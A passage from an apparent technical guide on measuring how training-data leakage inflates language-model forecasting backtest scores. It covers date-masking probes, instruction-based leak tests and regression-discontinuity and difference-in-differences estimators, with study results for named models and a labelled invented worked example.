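The return is in percentage points, and the other terms account for differences between companies and between days. The third coefficient, the *interaction term*, tests whether the model's signals predict returns better when the model gives a definite answer in the date-only probe.

When LAP is 0, a signal one step higher predicts a return 0.141 points higher. When LAP is 1, the difference is 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points, more than twice as large. This interaction between LAP and the signal was statistically significant, and remained so after the researchers controlled for the model's confidence in its judgement of the headline. The interaction was weaker but still significant when the model predicted companies' investment spending from transcripts of calls with investors.

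The reasoning behind the test is close to Zhang and Stadie's formula for partial recall. A contaminated forecast equals the uncontaminated forecast plus γL times the unpredictable part of the outcome. L is how strongly the model remembers the outcome, with LAP as a proxy, and γ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. This multiplies the expected squared error by (1 − γL)², so γL corresponds to Zhang and Stadie's w. A positive interaction suggests that γ is above zero but does not show how large it is.

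Dramatic news could also explain the result, because it moves share prices further and gets more coverage, which makes it easier to remember. The model's signals could then predict larger returns on high-LAP days even if the model never used its memory. The company and day terms do not rule this out, because they adjust for average returns, not for how strongly prices respond to news. A tester could check this by adding an interaction between the signal and the usual size of the company's price movements.

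Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024, and the interaction was no longer significant. This is a weak check because LAP was almost exactly zero for every headline, leaving hardly any variation to test. Each one-step increase in the signal still predicted a return 0.436 points higher in 2024, so the model's success with headlines did not depend entirely on memory.

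An insignificant interaction may mean that the model did not use its memory, that the sample was too small, or that LAP did not vary enough. The last problem particularly affects strong models. Jia could not estimate a similar interaction for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.4-mini, because these models gave a direction for nearly every month before their cutoffs.

Arunkumar and colleagues also had a small sample. They added models' readings of Federal Reserve documents to a forecast of US economic growth. Models whose training data could have included the outcomes changed the forecast error by between −3.4% and +0.9%, compared with the date-limited baseline. With only 50 quarters, the test could not reliably detect improvements smaller than about 9% to 13%, so it does not rule out an effect of memory.

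### Changing the names, data or date

Altered prompts can show which part of a question prompts a model to use what it remembers. In HindsightBench, Jia gave 15 models US economic data for months from January 2005 to June 2026 and asked for eight predictions about the market. Each month's data came in four versions:

- **Revealed:** the data, the date and other context from the time.
- **Date-only:** the data and the date, without the context.
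- **Masked:** the data alone.
- **Moved:** the data with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

(In this list, "date-only" means that the date is the only clue to the period, not that the prompt contains nothing else.)

The study measures how much more often a model predicts a falling market in 11 crisis months, such as October 2008, than in 36 calm ones. The effect of the date is this gap in the date-only version minus the gap in the masked version. For the moved version, Jia calculates the gap twice, classifying the months as crisis or calm first by their false dates and then by their true ones. If the gap based on false dates is larger, the models' crisis predictions follow the date on the prompt more than the data in it.

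The table shows four of the models. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Recalled market direction correctly | Dated masked data to the right year | Effect of the date | Effect of moving the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | +21.5 | +16.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69% | 20% | +38.3 | +49.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72% | 9% | +19.3 | +18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68% | 18% | −4.7 | +0.8 |

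Llama recalled past market movements better than chance, but its two effects are indistinguishable from zero. Recall alone therefore does not show that a model will use its memory in a task. All six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025 responded to both the date and the moved date.

For every masked month before its cutoff, GPT-5.5 worked out the year from the economic figures alone. Removing names and dates from a news question may be just as ineffective if the remaining details identify the event. If a score stays the same after masking, either the model didn't need its memory or it recognized the event anyway.

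A lower score after masking is ambiguous too, because names and dates also let a model use knowledge that a forecaster could legitimately have had. A forecaster in November 2008 would have known that the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed in September, even if the data table did not mention it. The effect of the date in HindsightBench includes the use of such knowledge. Moving the date shows that a model gives it a lot of weight compared with the data, but not whether the model is drawing on facts from before or after that date. Jia acknowledges that the models may be using general knowledge of a period rather than recalling a particular outcome.

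The revealed version helps locate the cause of the gap. For GPT-5.4-mini, the context added 19.4 points to the gap and the date added 14.4. A tester who compared only the revealed and masked versions would have seen the total but could easily have attributed all of it to the date.

Results can also depend on how a provider runs a model. The date's effect on Qwen3.6-27B fell from 19.3 to 5.6 points when Jia ran the same model with its numbers stored at higher precision. Users of a closed model usually cannot see this setting, so they should run all versions of a prompt close together in time and record the model version. They should also turn off web search, because it can let a model answer correctly without remembering the outcome.

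### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

*ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can keep a model from using what it remembers. In one of four tasks, the researchers told models to assume that it was a week, a month or a year before an unpredictable event, then asked for the event's exact date. They included only events whose dates the model could recall without this instruction, and counted a correct date as a leak.

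The table shows the percentage of answers that leaked when the assumed date was a week before the event.

| Model | Assumed date only | Told not to use later information | Asked afterwards to check its answer and redo it if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3% | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% | 26.7% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.4% | 97.7% | 20.0% |

Leaks were less common when the assumed date was a year before the event, at 12.1% for GPT-4o without further instructions. These models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current ones. The more recent FinDendro results for GPT-5 suggest that the problem persists.

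The percentages may also contain errors. In the paper's example question, a model must assume that it is 28 January 2012 and say when the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* ran aground. The ship ran aground on 13 January, before the assumed date, so the correct answer would not be a leak. The date could be a misprint, but the example shows why testers should check that each assumed date comes before the event.

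Fewer leaks do not necessarily mean better forecasts. In another task, the models predicted share prices a year ahead, and a prediction within 3% of the true price counted as a leak. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information cut its leak rate from 86.6% to 7.2%. But the average difference between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from $72 to $491, so many of the new predictions must have been unreasonable. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured answer quality in three of the tasks. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) also recommends measuring quality, since a model can avoid leaks by giving useless answers.

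If a model gives the outcome despite the instruction, the instruction has failed. If it does not, the tester has learned only that the model can withhold the answer, since its memory of the outcome may still affect its forecasts.

### Checking each claim in an explanation

The claim-level method of Zhang and colleagues can show whether a model's written reasoning contains later facts. A program sorts the claims in the reasoning into nine categories. Claims in some categories are always safe, claims in others are always leaks, and the rest need a date, which the program looks for in several outside sources.

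The leakage score weights each claim by how far it moves the forecast. Suppose a model gives two reasons for expecting Ruiz's appointment. The first is that a newspaper called her the favourite on 1 June, which moves the forecast by 15 percentage points. The second is that her seat on a bank committee became vacant on 5 June, which moves it by 5 points. With an as-of date of 2 June, the second claim has leaked, so the score is 5/(15 + 5) = 25%.

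The method can also detect leaks from search results. On questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, the score was at most 0.6% without search but 17% to 19% with access to date-filtered search. The models could not have remembered these outcomes, so the later facts must have come mainly from the search results.

A leaked claim with a large influence on an answer is good evidence that later information affected it, though the tester should check that the model didn't invent the claim. An explanation without leaked claims is weaker evidence that the model didn't use later information. When the researchers had Qwen3.5-35B review its own reasoning, the leakage score fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but the Brier score hardly changed, from 0.195 to 0.201. Either the leaked claims had contributed little to the model's accuracy, or the model kept using what it remembered without writing it down.

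### A worked probe for one event

Suppose a developer states a cutoff of 31 May, so that Ruiz's appointment on 3 June appears safe, but the tester suspects that the training data run later. The developer released the model on 20 September. The tester turns off search, uses the API with their own system prompt, and asks each of these questions 20 times in separate conversations:

1. "Who did the finance ministry name as central bank governor in June? Answer only from memory. If you do not recall, reply 'unknown'."
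2. The same question with the three candidates' names and no option to answer "unknown".
3. "On what day in June did the ministry announce the new governor?"
4. "It is 2 June. How likely is it that Ana Ruiz will be named governor by 10 June?", together with the newspaper article from 1 June that calls her the favourite.
5. The fourth question with every name replaced by a letter.
6. The fourth question with the article edited so that a rival is the favourite.

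For comparison, the tester asks the same questions about ten similar appointments that ministries announced after 20 September. The model cannot remember these, so its answers show how well it guesses. The results below are invented.

| Question | Ruiz | Later appointments, average | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Names the winner | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Memory, unless Ruiz was an unusually obvious choice |
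| 2. Picks the winner from three | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | The same |
| 3. Gives the right day | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | Memory, if no earlier report gave the day |
| 4. Forecast for the winner | 93% | 48% | Memory or strong evidence before the announcement |
| 5. Forecast without names | 45% | 44% | The names matter, perhaps for legitimate reasons |
| 6. Forecast with a rival as favourite | 88% | 20% | The model is relying on something other than the article |

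The third question gives the clearest evidence because it asks for a detail that was not in the earlier coverage. The first two are easier to explain as guesses, since the model may have learned that Ruiz was the favourite. The forecasts suggest that the model is using the remembered outcome. Together, these results would justify dropping the forecasting question from the test.

Even if the model had never named Ruiz in answer to the first question, it could still have remembered her appointment. A model that names her 10% of the time on average has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of never naming her in 20 attempts. The model might also recall the appointment only when a prompt contains more details, as the forecasting question does. A positive result is therefore a good reason to remove an event that passed the date check, but a negative result doesn't justify keeping one that failed.

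## Estimating how much leaked answers raise a score

Probing a model about Ana Ruiz's appointment can show that it remembers the outcome. A tester who has run a whole backtest also needs to know how much such memories raised the score. Testers usually compare the model's scores on events from before and after its training cutoff, and take better scores on the older events as a sign of leakage.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

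Between 2020 and 2024, accuracy on Daily Oracle's news questions fell for every model that Dai and colleagues tested. Average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.68% to 50.74%, a relative drop of 21.55%. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.30% to 51.69%, a relative drop of 11.33%.

Across the five models with known cutoffs and both types of question, accuracy fell faster after the cutoff than before it in six of ten comparisons. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.23% a year before its cutoff and 18.54% a year afterwards, but its true-or-false accuracy fell by 5.83% a year before the cutoff and 1.96% a year afterwards.

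Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to missing knowledge of recent events and to outdated representations of language inside the models, not to leaked answers. Their main evidence is that most models still got worse over time when given the article containing the answer. Remembering the outcome should matter little in that test, so leakage cannot explain the whole decline. Leakage could still have raised scores in the main test, where the models had no article.

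For the LEAF benchmark, Tan and colleagues had two models predict share-price movements from a company's name, the date and recent prices. Accuracy was on average 147% higher for January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' training cutoffs, than for October 2025 to April 2026. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted whether prices would be up, down or flat after six months with 92% accuracy in the earlier period and 46% in the later one. The researchers interpret the gain as memorization, which is the most likely explanation for the highest scores because share prices are so hard to predict.

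The 147% average overstates the typical gain, however. The median of the 16 relative gains is about 99%. Two gains, of 406% and 770%, raise the average, and both come from Claude 4.6 Opus, which scored below 10% in the later period on a task where guessing would score 20%. The market may also have been easier to predict in one period than in the other, and the comparison does not correct for that.

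### A gap without leakage

Zhang and Stadie tested the usual check on five leading models, using ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They measured how much each model's Brier score improved on a human forecast made at the time, then compared the earlier half of the questions with the later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester using the usual check would have suspected leakage in all four, although every outcome came after their cutoffs.

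These gaps probably arose because the models' legitimate knowledge was fresher for the earlier questions. When the researchers restricted all five models to the same questions from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was statistically significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the original gaps therefore depended on how long a period the questions covered.

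This second result is weak evidence that the stated cutoffs were right, although Zhang and Stadie also use it to support that claim. Even if a model's training data had run a few months past a stated cutoff in 2024 or early 2025, its gap would have disappeared in questions from spring 2026.

### Leakage without a gap

The estimate can also be too low. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 1,643 reasoning questions from mathematics and physics papers posted online between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models scored an average of 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from papers posted after their training cutoffs. The reverse might be expected, because training data commonly include papers like these.

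The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers. This time, the three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on papers from after their cutoffs. On a similar set of questions from an earlier collection of papers, three other models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower. These differences are small, but they show that the result of the check can depend on how the questions are written.

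A third experiment is closer to news benchmarks. The researchers made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's dated list of current events, then had a model reword them without changing the answers. With the original wording, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower after its cutoff. With the new wording, the drop was 4.99 points. GPT-3.5-turbo's drop shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4's drop of 1.04 points became a rise of 2.81. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures.

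One explanation is that models rely less on what they have memorized when answering reworded questions. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the training data of the open model OLMo 2. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's response to each question. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the reasoning questions.

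If a question does not prompt the model to use its memory, the leak does little to raise the score. But the researchers warn that contamination can inflate a score even when the score does not decline on questions from newer papers. They suggest that those papers may have produced easier questions, which would offset the loss of memorized answers.

### Why scores alone cannot measure inflation

Zhang and Stadie prove that no analysis of a backtest's forecasts and outcomes can measure inflation without outside information. They make two assumptions: leaked answers do not worsen the average score before the cutoff, and there are none after it. The observed score before the cutoff is then:

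observed Brier score = honest Brier score − inflation

The tester sees only the left side. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.23 on later ones. The table gives four explanations of the 0.14.

| Explanation | Honest score | Inflation | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model legitimately knew more about the earlier period | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
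| Recency and leakage both helped | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Leakage accounts for the whole gap | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| The honest forecasts were as bad as possible | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The proof extends this table to every honest score between 0.14 and 1, the worst possible Brier score. Inflation is the honest score minus 0.14, so it could be anything from 0 to 0.86. Every value in that range satisfies both assumptions and is consistent with exactly the same forecasts and outcomes, so the data cannot distinguish between them. More questions would make the 0.14 more precise but would not narrow the range.

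A tester can rule out the most extreme values by assuming that, without leaked answers, the model would do no worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. That still leaves a range from 0 to 0.11, so leakage could account for anywhere from none to all of the gap.

To narrow the range further, a tester needs evidence of how the model would have scored without the leaked answers. Zhang and Stadie describe two ways to get it, both borrowed from economics.

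### Estimator 1: the jump at a known cutoff

The first method, *regression discontinuity*, relies on a difference in timing. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized outcomes should stop at the cutoff. A sudden worsening of the score at the cutoff is therefore a sign of leakage. A tester can measure it in four steps:

1. Date each question by the earliest report that states the outcome, and count the days between that date and the cutoff.
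2. Keep the questions that fall within a set period on either side, such as 90 days.
3. Fit one line to the Brier scores before the cutoff and another to those after it.
4. Extend both lines to the cutoff and subtract:

J = score just after the cutoff − score just before it

Suppose the model in the example has a cutoff of 5 June. The line for earlier questions rises from 0.13 to 0.15 at the cutoff, and the line for later ones starts at 0.21 and rises to 0.25. The averages are 0.14 and 0.23, so the usual check gives a gap of 0.09. The jump at the cutoff is 0.21 − 0.15 = 0.06, and the other 0.03 comes from gradual change on each side.

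The main assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff. A switch to harder questions in the same month would produce a false jump. The tester can check for this by repeating the calculation at dates with no cutoff, where the result should be close to zero, and by trying different periods and slightly different cutoffs.

Three things can make the jump too small:

- **Late coverage.** The model has memorized fewer outcomes from the last weeks before the cutoff.
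- **Outcomes that were almost settled.** A model can forecast these well without a leak, even when the result came after the cutoff.
- **Wrong dates.** A tester who dated Ruiz's appointment by the profile of 7 June would put it on the clean side of a 5 June cutoff, where a memorized answer would reduce the jump.

The jump also reflects inflation only for questions close to the cutoff, and older events may have leaked more. To estimate inflation for the whole earlier period, the tester would have to assume that, without leaks, scores before the cutoff would have followed the same trend as scores after it.

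### Estimator 2: comparison with a clean control model

The second method, *difference-in-differences*, uses another model to estimate the effect of recency. This control model must not have learned any of the outcomes, so its own cutoff has to precede all the test questions. The tester then takes these steps:

1. Run both models on the same questions, from before and after the target model's cutoff.
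2. Calculate how much each model's Brier score changes between the two periods.
3. Subtract the control's change from the target's:

B = (target after − target before) − (control after − control before)

| Model | Before the target's cutoff | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The estimated inflation is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. The estimate holds even if the control is a worse forecaster overall, because a constant difference between the models cancels out. If the mix of questions differs between the periods, the tester should weight the later questions to match the earlier ones.

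The estimate depends on assuming that, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount. This assumption is hard to satisfy because the control needs an earlier cutoff but should lose accuracy at the same rate as the target. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, its score will change too little and the estimated inflation will be too large. When Zhang and Stadie replaced a matched control, GPT-5, with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, their estimate for one model rose from 0.020 to 0.055, though neither figure differed significantly from zero. A control whose score changes too much can hide leakage.

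They suggest several checks:

- Probe the control with only the dates of test events, to see whether it remembers any outcomes.
- Repeat the calculation at dates when neither model had a cutoff.
- Try a second control and see whether the estimates agree.
- Compare the trends of the two models on questions from after both cutoffs, where neither can have learned the answers.

The last check shows the direction of any bias and can suggest its size. Suppose the target's lead over the control shrinks by 0.002 a month on the clean questions, and the questions after the target's cutoff resolve on average five months later than those before it. If the lead shrank at the same rate throughout, the estimate of inflation is 0.002 × 5 = 0.01 too high.

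### The adjusted score

Once the tester has an estimate of B, correcting the score is simple. For the Brier score, where lower is better, they add it:

adjusted score = 0.14 + 0.05 = 0.19

Adjusted accuracy is measured accuracy minus the estimated inflation from leaked answers. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and the estimated inflation is 8 percentage points, its adjusted accuracy is 62%.

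The tester should also report a confidence interval. If the 95% interval for B is 0.02 to 0.08, the adjusted Brier score runs from 0.16 to 0.22, before allowing for uncertainty in the measured score. Answers to questions about the same event tend to be right or wrong together, so the tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole event clusters. Treating questions as independent would make the interval too narrow.

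Zhang and Stadie advise against correcting a whole score with the jump J alone, because J measures leakage only near the cutoff. In the example, the tester could report a jump of 0.06 but should not add it to the score for the whole earlier period.

### Why paraphrase probes cannot measure inflation

A third method needs neither a known cutoff nor a control model. The tester asks each question in several wordings and averages the forecasts, which reduces the effect of any one wording. The tester then checks whether the average forecast, P, is related to its error, Y − P, where Y is the outcome.

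If a model partly remembers an outcome, its forecast moves towards the outcome but stops short. Events with higher forecasts then happen even more often than those forecasts imply, so P and Y − P have a positive covariance (they tend to rise together). Under the partial-recall formula, with the same recall weight w for every question and honest forecasts that are accurate on average, the covariance is:

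w(1 − w) × average of c(1 − c)

Here c is the honest forecast. The factor w(1 − w) is 0.16 whether w is 0.2 or 0.8, but leakage removes 36% of the honest Brier score when w is 0.2 and 96% when w is 0.8. The same covariance can therefore correspond to very different amounts of inflation. If the model remembers every answer perfectly, no error remains and the covariance is zero, as it is with no leakage.

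Poor calibration also distorts the result. Overconfidence makes forecasts too extreme, which lowers the covariance, while underconfidence can make it positive without any leakage. Before computing the covariance, the tester has to correct the probabilities using questions whose answers cannot have leaked.

This correction proved unreliable when Zhang and Stadie tested Qwen3.5 with eight wordings of each question. One standard calibration method gave a significant positive result of 0.0100, while another gave 0.0058, which was not significant. The experiment failed a stability check they had set in advance, so they treat the method only as a possible sign of leakage.

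### Testing the estimators on planted answers

Zhang and Stadie tested the estimators on the twin models from their dose experiment, since they knew that only one twin had learned the outcomes. Within 90 days of the artificial cutoff, the jump was +0.052 for the twin with leaked answers and a non-significant +0.012 for the other. At a date 120 days earlier, where there should have been no jump, the estimate for the twin with leaked answers was −0.014.

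The usual check would also have worked here. It gave gaps of +0.053 and +0.001, so recency caused almost no gap for the clean twin. The experiment shows that a jump can reveal leakage, but not that the method can separate leakage from a strong recency effect.

The researchers tested that case in simulations where skill unaided by leaked answers declined smoothly across the cutoff. The estimated jump was about zero without leakage, 0.039 with a recall weight of 0.3, and 0.065 with a recall weight of 0.6. But the method assumes this smooth trend, which real models may not have.

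The twins also showed that the jump can overstate inflation. Averaged over all questions with planted or withheld answers, the leaked answers improved the Brier score by only 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. Zhang and Stadie divide the jump into three parts:

| Part of the jump | Size |
|---|---|
| Memorized outcomes | 0.025 |
| Side effects on questions whose answers the model had not learned | 0.015 |
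| The clean twin's own jump | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.052 |

The planted outcomes caused a bias towards answering "no", which produced the side effects. This bias did little harm to scores before the cutoff but worsened them afterwards. The jump therefore reflects both a better score before the cutoff and a worse one after it. None of the three parts was statistically significant on its own, so the division is approximate. Ordinary training data probably cause less of this bias than thousands of documents planted at once.

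### No clear leakage in most recent models

Zhang and Stadie then applied both ideas to commercial and open models, using 1,646 resolved prediction-market and forecasting-platform questions from ForecastBench. In one test, they looked for a jump at each model's cutoff, using two models with later cutoffs for comparison. In another, they compared five models with GPT-5 before and after July 2025.

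The detection limit in the table is the effect size that a test would find 80% of the time. Both figures are in Brier score units.

| Model | Boundary | Estimate | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Own cutoff | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Own cutoff | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Own cutoff | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Own cutoff | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | July 2025 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
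| Kimi-K2.6 | July 2025 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2025 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | July 2025 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | July 2025 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the estimates is significantly positive, but the models may still have been trained on leaked answers. In the twin experiment, 16 planted documents per question improved scores by about 0.04, which is below every detection limit in the table. To halve a detection limit, a tester needs roughly four times as many independent questions.

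The July 2025 tests have further weaknesses. Qwen3.5's developer gives the model's cutoff only as 2026, so the model could have learned answers on both sides of the boundary. If leakage raised its scores equally on both, the estimate would be zero. The significantly negative results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 suggest that GPT-5 was a poor match for them, because leaked answers should not make forecasts worse.

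GPT-5 was also a questionable match for Qwen3.5. On questions whose answers neither model could have learned, Qwen3.5's advantage over GPT-5 fell by 0.0149 a month. Over the 9.5 months between the average dates of the two sets of questions, that trend would add 0.14 to the estimate, seven times the estimate itself. Zhang and Stadie use only the trend's direction, because they measured it months after the boundary. If the trend had the same direction earlier, it would have made leakage look larger, so it cannot explain why they found none.

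### A signal in GPT-5.5

One design did find a significant jump. ForecastBench keeps the forecasts that models submitted before anyone knew the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with such forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger before its December 2025 cutoff than after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124. They interpret this as a sign of leakage at the cutoff, on three assumptions:

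- **The archived forecasts are clean.** The models submitted them before the questions resolved, so they cannot contain memorized outcomes.
- **Without leakage, GPT-5.5's advantage would not have changed at the cutoff or drifted over time.** After the cutoff, it changed by only −0.0015 a month. Correcting for that trend reduces the jump to 0.074.
- **The stated cutoff is right to within about a month.** Moving the boundary 30 days later gave a jump of 0.037, close to the 0.036 expected if the true cutoff was in December. Moving it 60 days earlier gave a result that did not fit, but only 18 questions remained before that boundary.

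The second assumption is the least secure. The same method found a significant jump of 0.030 at 1 April 2026, which is not a cutoff date for GPT-5.5. Across all such checks, including some on another model, the largest false jump was 0.048. The jump at GPT-5.5's actual cutoff and the lower end of its confidence interval are both larger than this, but the estimate includes only 60 questions from before the cutoff.

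The cross-model test in the table gave a smaller, non-significant figure of 0.034 for the same model and cutoff. Its two comparison models had cutoffs in January 2026, so they could have memorized many of the same outcomes. If so, subtracting their scores would have removed some of the leakage the test was meant to measure. Archived forecasts do not have this problem, so they are the better comparison here. However, the 0.078 is an effect at the cutoff and is not a valid correction for GPT-5.5's score as a whole.

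### Dated coding problems

As a further check, Zhang and Stadie applied the jump method to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by the contests where they first appeared. Earlier work had found signs of contamination in this benchmark. To allow for contests becoming harder over time, they compared each model with others whose cutoffs came later than the problems near the boundary.

GPT-4o's success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher just before its October 2023 cutoff than just after it, relative to the comparison models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cutoff was April 2024, the difference was 9.5 points. Both differences were significant, and neither model showed a significant difference at any of the other five dates tested. After the researchers adjusted for problem difficulty, GPT-4o's difference remained significant, but Claude's became only marginally significant.

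The method worked less well on newer models. Of the four tested, two had jumps close to zero and a third had an inconclusive result. GPT-5's jump was −11.9 points and statistically significant, which leakage cannot explain. The comparison models had improved more than GPT-5 on the later problems, so the assumption of equal change did not hold.

The researchers also tried to use GPT-4o's jump to correct its whole score. Extending the trend from after the cutoff gave corrections between −10.5 and +17.2 points, depending on the shape of the curve and how much post-cutoff data they used. An older version of GPT-4 was uncontaminated on every problem, but its results over time did not follow GPT-4o's closely enough for it to serve as a control. They therefore reported the jump and left the overall score uncorrected.
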